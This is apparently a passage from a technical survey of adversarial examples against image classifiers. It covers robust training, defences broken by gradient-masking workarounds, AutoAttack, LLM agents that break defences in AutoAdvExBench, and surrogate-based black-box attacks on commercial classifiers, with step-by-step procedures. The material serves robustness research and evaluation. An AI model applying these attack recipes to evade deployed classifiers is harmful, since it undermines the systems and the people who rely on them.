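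Robustness also required a larger network. An ordinary classifier has to separate only the training pictures, but a robust one has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each picture, which can require a much more intricate boundary. The smallest MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, could learn digits with ordinary training, but under PGD training it gave every picture the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

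### How training on one step can suddenly fail

Training on FGSM examples would avoid most of the extra computation. When Mądry and colleagues trained the wide CIFAR-10 network this way, it correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered pictures, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.0% of PGD examples.

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks it during the training of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Until about the 23rd pass through the data, the loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD abruptly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

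They also measured how consistently the input gradient keeps its direction within the budget, by comparing the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point nearby. An alignment of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Within one pass through the data, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

That drop explains the failure, since FGSM depends on a steady gradient. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the one point that FGSM reaches. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at the original picture no longer points toward a harmful change. In the second case, FGSM produces almost harmless pictures, so the network in effect trains on clean data, and its training loss stays low even though it isn't robust.

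A network with a single layer of four filters failed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies faint noise, and setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the failure to individual filters in deep networks.

Starting FGSM from a random point helps, but only up to a limit. In Wong and colleagues' experiments at 8/255, it raised final accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.06%. They suggested that the random start exposes the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD training example to a corner of the budget, where each value changes by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety wasn't the cause. A random start mainly shortens the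 average perturbation, keeping it small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold. Shortening the FGSM step to 7/255, without any randomness, worked equally well.

With a budget of 10/255, training from a random start collapsed again. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it also collapsed when training ran longer. The random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even two-step PGD failed at larger budgets. They prevented the collapse by penalizing misaligned gradients, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

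Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the weights through a collapse at intervals of 100 batches. In one interval, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the recent weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, and about three quarters of the robustness disappeared while the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. Because the training loss is so flat along this line, its gradient doesn't push the weights back.

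Pan's remedy is to check robustness after each pass and, if robustness has dropped by more than eight points, reset the weights to their running average. Combined with a stronger one-step method, this reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 in about half the time of multi-step training that also averages weights, which reached 50.49%. None of the four runs collapsed, whereas two of four did without the reset. However, Pan calculates that four successful runs are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

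### Robust to which changes?

Each of these networks was trained against one norm and one budget. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network held up well to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, its training budget, but failed sharply when the changes were slightly larger. This happened because only three of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each set every pixel below a cutoff to zero. Most of an MNIST picture is black, so this layer erased small changes to the background but let slightly larger ones through.

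The same network appeared to resist large ℓ2 changes, even some that could confuse a person. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to gradient masking in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Changing a black pixel has no effect on the output until its value passes the cutoff, so its gradient is zero and an ℓ2 version of PGD has no slope to follow. An attacker can still fool the network by pushing a few pixels past the cutoff. When they included attacks that need no gradients, a network of the same design kept only 11.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 2. The 2017 tests had still found good accuracy at more than twice that size.

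On CIFAR-10 the main gap is between ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, an attacker can change 12 of the 3,072 values from 0 to 1, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't allow. But the attacker can't change every value by 8/255, because those changes add up to about 96. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models*, trained the same 18-layer network against each norm separately, and then against whichever of the three attacks did the most damage to each picture. The last column counts only pictures that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

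| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Worst of the three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |

So a network that scored 48.1% under the usual test had almost no robustness to a different kind of small change. Training on the worst of the three closed most of the gap but took nearly three times as much computation as training against one norm. Croce and Hein also found a method that needs less computation: take a finished robust network and train it briefly on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Three passes through the training data raised one large network's accuracy against all three norms from 8.1% to 51.2%, though its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

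Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their invented task, each input has one strong clue to the label and many weak ones. A small ℓ∞ budget can reverse all the weak clues at once but can't overturn the strong one, while a small ℓ1 budget can flip the strong clue but can't reverse enough of the weak ones. For suitable budgets, no classifier does better on average against the two attacks than one that always gives the same answer. The conflict is evidently less severe for photographs. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and a smaller ℓ1 budget than Croce and Hein's, joint training reached 61.1% against both attacks, while networks trained against only one attack reached 71.0% and 66.2% against their respective attacks.

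Training against ℓ∞ attacks can also leave a network vulnerable to changes that no pixel norm describes well, such as rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, either an ℓ∞ attack or a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to three pixels.

The problem persists in newer models. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench ranking and found that robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst of several norms than under ℓ∞ alone. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), a defence designed for several norms at once, correctly classifies 39.65% of pictures under all three norms on a 100-class version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's but ten times as many classes, it correctly classifies only 18.23%.

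## Defences that hid the gradient and were broken

Adversarial training is slow and somewhat lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so researchers kept looking for defences without these drawbacks. Several seemed to work better, many of them because of gradient masking. With gradient masking, the network still makes the same errors, but its gradient no longer guides attacks such as PGD to them.

The best-known evidence comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six completely and one partially. Two of the three researchers had already broken an earlier defence that failed for the same reason.

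### Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. It uses a softmax that divides every score by a constant T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

Here Zᵢ is the score for class i and pᵢ is its probability. A first network trains on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100. A second network of the same design then trains at the same temperature, using the first network's output probabilities as labels, such as 80% "7" and 20% "1" for one picture. After training, the second network runs at T = 1. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

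A network trained with its scores divided by T = 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. When T is set back to 1, those scores enter the softmax at full size. Suppose the right class scores 5 higher than the only other class in an ordinary network and 500 higher in the distilled one. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.0067 in the first network and about 10⁻²¹⁷ in the second. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the second probability as zero. The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1, so an attack that follows this slope makes no change to the picture.

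Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made three small changes to a standard attack, one of which was to scale the scores back down before the softmax. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 96.4% of MNIST digits while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced what researchers now call the Carlini-Wagner attack. Like the 2013 attack, it looks for a short perturbation that produces a target label t, but it drops the usual loss. For ℓ2 changes it solves

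minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner maximum is the highest score of any class other than t. While another class scores higher than t, f is positive and the attack tries to reduce the gap. With κ = 0, f stops falling once t's score equals the inner maximum, and the attack can then improve only by shortening δ. With a larger κ, the attack continues until t leads by κ, and the resulting examples fool the network with higher confidence. Carlini and Wagner made such examples on ordinary networks and used them to fool distilled ones.

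Using the scores restores the gradient because it bypasses the softmax. In the example above, f starts at 500 and has a slope of +1 with respect to the leading score and −1 with respect to the target's score. Those slopes would be the same if f started at 5.

The attack also sets the weight c by binary search, because the smallest c that works usually gives a nearly minimal perturbation. It writes each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so it can adjust w freely without producing an invalid image.

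The attack succeeded against distilled networks with T = 100 on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 picture tested, although distillation increased the perturbations' average ℓ2 length from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Masking may not be the only reason FGSM fails against these networks, since it still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T, and they could not explain why.

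### A rounding step with no slope

For the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues chose defences whose designers argued that the defences would withstand a white-box attacker. They left out two defences with proofs of robustness and one meant only for black-box attackers, and kept their changes to the inputs within the size limits the designers had set. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and found three forms of it.

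Shattered gradients come from steps without a usable derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds each brightness value x to the nearest tenth, r, to remove small perturbations, and the loss is 3r. If x = 0.53, then r = 0.5 and the loss is 1.5. Nudging x to 0.531 changes neither r nor the loss. The true gradient is zero here and almost everywhere else, so PGD does not change x.

Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the defence unchanged on the forward pass, which computes the output, and replacing it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For rounding, the simplest approximation treats r as equal to x. The attacker therefore takes the slope of r with respect to x to be 1, which makes the slope of the loss 3 × 1 = 3. Because this slope is positive, the attacker raises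 x in steps of 2/255, to 0.538, 0.546 and 0.554. After the first two steps, r and the loss are unchanged. At the third, r rises to 0.6 and the loss to 1.8.

A value that starts at 0.51 can't reach the next edge, 0.55, within a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. But if brightness values are spread evenly, about 31% of them can reach an edge, and crossing it changes r by 0.1, roughly three times the budget. The average change in r is 0.031, the same as it would be without rounding. So the stand-in gives the right slope on average, though it is wrong for almost every individual value.

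The attack has to run the real defence on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

One of the nine, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 they reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% in combination with adversarial training. Examples transferred from another network cut the 80% to 67%, which was a warning sign because an attacker without the gradient should not do better than one who has it. When an attack replaced the encoding's steps with ramps on the backward pass, accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding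 alone and to 30% for the combination. The combination did worse than adversarial training alone because it had trained against an attack too weak to find its errors.

### Random and very deep defences

Another of the nine defences resizes each ImageNet picture at random and then pads it with a random border. The gradient for one random draw can point the wrong way for the next. Suppose the gradient entry for one pixel is +0.9, −0.6 and +0.3 on three draws. An attacker who saw only the second would darken the pixel, but the average is +0.2, so on the whole brightening it does more damage. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) follows this average. With t for a random transformation and k for the number of draws,

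∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x), y)

The designers' strongest attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, and they thought attacking over more of the randomness was computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times they tested it. Against a defence that switches off units at random, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%.

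Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times, each time on the previous output. Over 100 passes, halving the gradient each time shrinks it by a factor of about 10³⁰, and doubling it each time increases it by the same factor. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both work this way, searching for a picture that is similar to the input but typical under a generative model, then classifying that picture instead.

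Attackers can avoid differentiating through the search by using reparameterisation. They write the picture as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only pictures that the search would leave unchanged, and follow the gradient with respect to z. For Defense-GAN, h is the generative model itself, and Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the pictures it can produce. A perfect search would have returned those digits unaltered, but the real search altered them and the attack failed. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, which made Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only in part. BPDA also reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from a reported 46% to 9%.

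| Defence | Masking | Data | Accuracy under the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the picture | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring examples | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Switching off units at random | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
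| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The figures are for each defence alone, without the adversarial training that some designers added. The perturbation budget differs between rows, and in the last row it is about half the usual 8/255.

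Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking that an evaluator can look for without knowing the cause:

- A single-step attack beats a multi-step one, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of pictures, although such an attacker could replace the picture altogether.
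- Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget turns up errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack success rate.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

After these failures, designers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them using existing techniques. The designers had often copied attacks that broke an earlier defence, without thinking enough about how the new defence differed.

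One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask its gradient. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps from one flat stretch to another, and the gradient describes only the stretch where the attack currently is. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations per step. The designers had reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. The new attack reduced this to 0.16%.

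A second defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and measuring how the scores changed. PGD examples were detectable because the model's confidence in them was abnormally high, and Carlini-Wagner examples because they lay abnormally close to the boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs by using PGD to match the scores of an ordinary picture from another class, so that the model was no more confident in the altered picture than in a normal one, and the picture lay no closer to the boundary. The defence's designers had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks, but it detected this one only 17% of the time, and never when the attackers also averaged over the noise.

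A defence built on error-correcting codes passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which is mathematically equal to y but gives unstable gradients on a computer. Attackers could break the defence by removing that step. A randomised classifier sometimes misread unaltered digits, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the classifier got it wrong.

Combining defences has not helped much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences were hardly stronger than their parts. Tramèr and colleagues later found that many defences that their designers had combined with adversarial training left the network less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

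### AutoAttack and its limits

Few researchers have the time or the skill to build a new attack for every defence. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the usual loss, with a step size that adapts when progress stalls.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss: the gap between the right score and the highest wrong one, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the inflated scores of defensive distillation would not hide its gradient.
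- **FAB** looks for the shortest way to the decision boundary instead of the highest loss.
- **Square** is a query attack. It changes random square patches, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradient at all.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran these attacks on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

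Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks can replace one built for the defence at hand, and a 2024 case supports them. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* gives a network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions of its intermediate layers. Under AutoAttack, it reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, close to or above the best results of the time. Within months, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, traced the result to gradient masking caused by the defence's randomness and how it combined predictions. Using standard adaptive techniques, they cut accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

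Even without masking, an attack that raises the loss can miss errors, because the altered picture with the highest loss isn't always one the classifier gets wrong. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered copies of the same picture. In the first, the right label has a probability of 30.25% and the strongest wrong label 20.24%, so the classifier is still right, although the loss is 1.196. In the second, the right label has a higher probability, 34.74%, and the loss is only 1.057, but the classifier is wrong because a single wrong label has 57.45%. An attack that selects the copy with the higher loss would choose the first and be recorded as a failure.

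Liu and colleagues' method therefore tries to raise the probability of the strongest wrong label above that of the right one, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack does with scores. It first lowers the probability of the right label, then lowers those of the other wrong labels in stages so that their probability moves to the strongest one. They report that this finds more adversarial examples than earlier gradient attacks. If so, some published robust accuracies are still too high.

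### Attacks written by language models

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". Some of the same researchers later tested how far language models could automate them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published image defences and asked them to produce adversarial images. The best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but 37% of those in their original research code. The best single model reported, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30% respectively.

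The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, shows where the agents got stuck. The benchmark has 24 exercises and 51 original implementations of defences, and an agent breaks a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unaltered images. Agents follow the steps a person would take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 original defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and carried out working FGSM attacks on 13 and PGD attacks on 11. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the model never found a fix. In one case, it handled a step that had no derivative by making up a gradient that was just the sum of the pixels. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library.

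Some implementations in this benchmark are simplified, so an agent's success on it doesn't prove that a defence is worthless. But the attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the first version. The models also date from 2025, and current ones probably do considerably better. *Claudini* (2026), in which agents write new attack algorithms against language models, argues that attacks of this kind should now be the minimum test for any new defence.

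### Who moves second

Athalye and colleagues describe the asymmetry behind this record. An attacker needs only one method that works, but a defender must show that none does. The defender must also settle on a defence first, which gives the attacker time to study it. Repairing a weakness produces a new defence, which the attacker can then study in turn. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to defences for language models, many of which also failed against stronger adaptive attacks.

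The record of published defences fits this argument. *AutoAdvExBench* counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective, and *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls robustness to small perturbations "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. The asymmetry puts the burden of proof on the defender, but it doesn't imply that every defence must fail. A mathematical proof meets that burden for the changes it covers.

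Adversarial training is the main exception among defences without a proof of robustness. When Athalye and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' defence on CIFAR-10 in 2018, its accuracy under attack was 47%, no lower than the 45.8% originally reported. AutoAttack later reduced this only to about 44%. The likely reason is that adversarial training leaves the gradient usable. Attacks on these networks make progress and often succeed, and Mądry and colleagues had already checked for the usual signs of gradient masking.

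Cascade adversarial training, a variant that adds examples made on an earlier network, also withstood testing in 2018. Its designers had claimed only 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' method keeps more than 70%. Athalye and colleagues say the claim was modest because the designers had tested the defence with the strong Carlini-Wagner attack before publishing.

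## Attacking online classifiers through a copy

A company that runs a classifier on its own servers hides the gradient more thoroughly than any masking defence, because outsiders can't see the weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) got around this by training a surrogate to imitate the hidden classifier. They used FGSM on the surrogate to alter pictures, then sent those pictures to the hidden classifier. Classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified between 84% and 96% of them.

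Biggio and colleagues had already trained a surrogate on a target's labels in 2013. The new attack added a way to generate most of the surrogate's training inputs, so the attacker needs only a handful of real ones.

### Building the surrogate

To create a target, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind. The service automatically trained a network on them and reported its accuracy, 94.97%, but did not reveal its design. The researchers then acted as outsiders who had never seen those digits and could only submit pictures and read the labels.

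1. Collect a few inputs. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST test digits, another from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a surrogate on those labels.
4. For each input, create a second one nearby, in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the larger set.
6. Run FGSM on the finished surrogate and send the results to the target.

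Step 4 is called Jacobian-based augmentation, after the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input value. If the target labelled x as class c, the new input is

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

where F_c is the surrogate's probability for class c and λ is the step size, here 0.1. A pixel at 0.4 goes to 0.5 if brightening it raises F_c, and to 0.3 if brightening lowers it. The arithmetic is the same as in FGSM, but the purpose is to find inputs whose labels help the surrogate learn the target's decision boundary. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose the inputs instead, the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise doesn't look like digits.

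Each round doubles the set, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds, and the target has to label all of them. To save queries, the researchers also tried extending only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round after the third, which reduces the total for six rounds to 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can alter any number of new pictures without querying the target.

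### What the three services got wrong

The attack used a budget of 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white, on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those altered with the surrogate that began with trackpad drawings. The surrogates were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, respectively. An attacker needs a surrogate that errs in the same directions as the target, which does not require high accuracy.

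To attack the Amazon and Google classifiers, Papernot and colleagues started from 100 test digits and compared two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and a linear classifier (logistic regression). The table gives the share of altered digits that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, linear surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
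| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with the saving | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The 2,000-query version also reversed the sign of λ every few rounds, which made the surrogates match their targets better.

These rates are of historical interest. The task had only ten classes, and the services trained their models on default settings. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was logistic regression, which may explain why the linear surrogate did so well there after 800 queries. The rates also include the 5% to 8% of unaltered digits that the services already misclassified. They depend heavily on the budget as well. Against a network the researchers trained locally, the attack succeeded on 22.35% of digits at a budget of 0.25 and on 85.22% at 0.5.

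### Why masking the gradient doesn't help

The attacker computes gradients only on the surrogate and needs only labels from the target. Masking a network's gradients barely changes the labels it gives, so a surrogate trained on those labels with an ordinary softmax has usable gradients even if the target's are zero.

Papernot had also proposed defensive distillation, and he and his colleagues tested that defence in this way. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network, but succeeded through a surrogate at every temperature they tried. The target doesn't need a gradient. In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow found that a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, misclassified 87.42% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression.

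Adversarial training gave mixed results. When Papernot and colleagues trained a target on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.4, the direct attack succeeded on 43.29% of digits and the attack through a surrogate on 71.25%, a sign of gradient masking. But when the training budget was 0.3, an attack of the same size through a surrogate succeeded on only 1.31%. They concluded that robustness to larger changes blocks the attack, although a single FGSM step is a weak test of that robustness.

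Gradient masking leaves the decision boundary roughly where it was. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this on MNIST in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. On average, one network's boundary was an ℓ2 distance of 1.64 from the digit along an adversarial direction. The boundary of a second, undefended network was 0.32 away from the first, and that of an adversarially trained network was 0.63 away. The perturbations in the paper had a length of 5, enough to cross all three boundaries.

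### When a perturbation transfers

Adding a small perturbation δ to a picture raises the target's loss by about δ · g, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. This is true however δ was made, so a perturbation made on a surrogate transfers if δ · g is large enough to push the picture over the target's decision boundary.

Suppose a picture has three values, and the two gradients are

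surrogate: (2, −1, 2)  target: (2, 2, 1)

Both have a length of 3. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the best attack on the surrogate is proportional to its gradient, δ = (0.2, −0.1, 0.2). The target's loss rises by

0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4

An attacker with the target's gradient could achieve a rise of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If a rise of 0.35 is enough to change the target's answer, the attack built on the copy transfers, even though it moves the second value the wrong way and the copy's and target's gradients are 64 degrees apart. If the target needs a rise of 0.5, the attack fails at a budget of 0.3 but succeeds at 0.375. If the target's gradient were (−1, 2, 2), its dot product with δ would be zero, so the attack would have no effect to a first approximation.

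Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general rule for ℓ2 attacks:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer, here 0.4/0.9, or 44%. The length of g depends on the target alone, so a target with small gradients is harder to attack from any surrogate. Tests on digits and Android malware supported both parts of the rule. Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler, strongly regularised surrogates usually worked better, because their loss varies less with the particular training examples. On the digits, this held even when the surrogate had only a fifth as much training data as the target.

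The rule seems to hold for large networks too, although their gradients align only weakly. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks and found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04. This is several times the 0.003 or so that is typical of two random directions among 150,528 values. Such weak alignment suggests that a transferred attack needs a much larger perturbation than a direct one, and the paper's test results are consistent with this. Perturbations averaging 1.2 to 1.6 brightness steps out of 255 always fooled the network they were made on, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the pictures correctly. At about 23 steps, the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%, while random noise of the same strength left it between 67% and 86%.

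A single gradient can't describe a change as large as 23 steps. The condition still holds if we replace g with the target's gradient averaged along the straight line from the original picture to the altered one. Liu and colleagues plotted the five networks' boundaries around one picture and found that the boundaries lined up well, although the networks' gradients at that picture were nearly perpendicular to one another.

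### Many shared directions

Even a weakly aligned direction can be enough, and a space with many dimensions has room for many of them. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions whose cosine with a given gradient is at least α is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of dimensions if that is smaller. The squares of these cosines can add up to at most 1, so with enough dimensions the limit is four directions for a cosine of 0.5 and 44 for a cosine of 0.15.

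They used this to count adversarial directions on MNIST. For an average digit they found about 44 perpendicular perturbations that fooled a simple fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the perturbations, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. So the two networks share a whole region of adversarial examples, and an attacker's perturbation can be far from the best direction and still fool both. For two convolutional networks the counts were only 15 and 2, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

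*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proved that such shared directions exist for linear classifiers and for large classes of two-layer ReLU networks, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

A targeted attack has to move a picture into the region of one particular label among a thousand, and the locations of those regions vary much more between networks than the boundary of the correct label's region does. When two networks tested by Liu and colleagues both misclassified a transferred picture, they gave it the same wrong label between 12% and 40% of the time, which is far above chance but too low for an attacker who wants a specific label.

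Their remedy was to attack several surrogates at once. With k surrogates, and pᵢ for the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label, the attack solves

minimise −log( (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k )

Each of the five networks was held out in turn, and the examples were made on the other four. The table compares the results with those from the best single surrogate.

| Held-out network | Any wrong label, one surrogate | Any wrong label, four | Chosen label, one surrogate | Chosen label, four |
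|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The larger changes in the targeted ensemble attack, about 30 brightness steps instead of 23, don't explain its gain. With a single surrogate and changes of about 31 steps, the chosen label still appeared at most 5% of the time.

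A simple calculation shows why more surrogates help. Suppose every network's gradient has a part common to all the networks, which makes up 2% of its squared length, and a private part perpendicular to the common part and to every other private part. The cosine between any two gradients is then 0.02. Averaging four gradients leaves the common part unchanged and halves the length of the private part, which raises the cosine with another network's gradient to 0.039. Averaging 64 raises it to 0.106.

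Liu and colleagues also sent their pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier. This was a stricter test than Papernot and colleagues' because Liu's team did not know the training data or the full list of labels, and did not use queries to build a surrogate. By their own subjective count, 76% of the targeted examples made with an ensemble of surrogates received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% received labels close to the chosen one. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. One picture of a rosehip, altered to be labeled "stupa", received the labels "Buddha, gold, temple".

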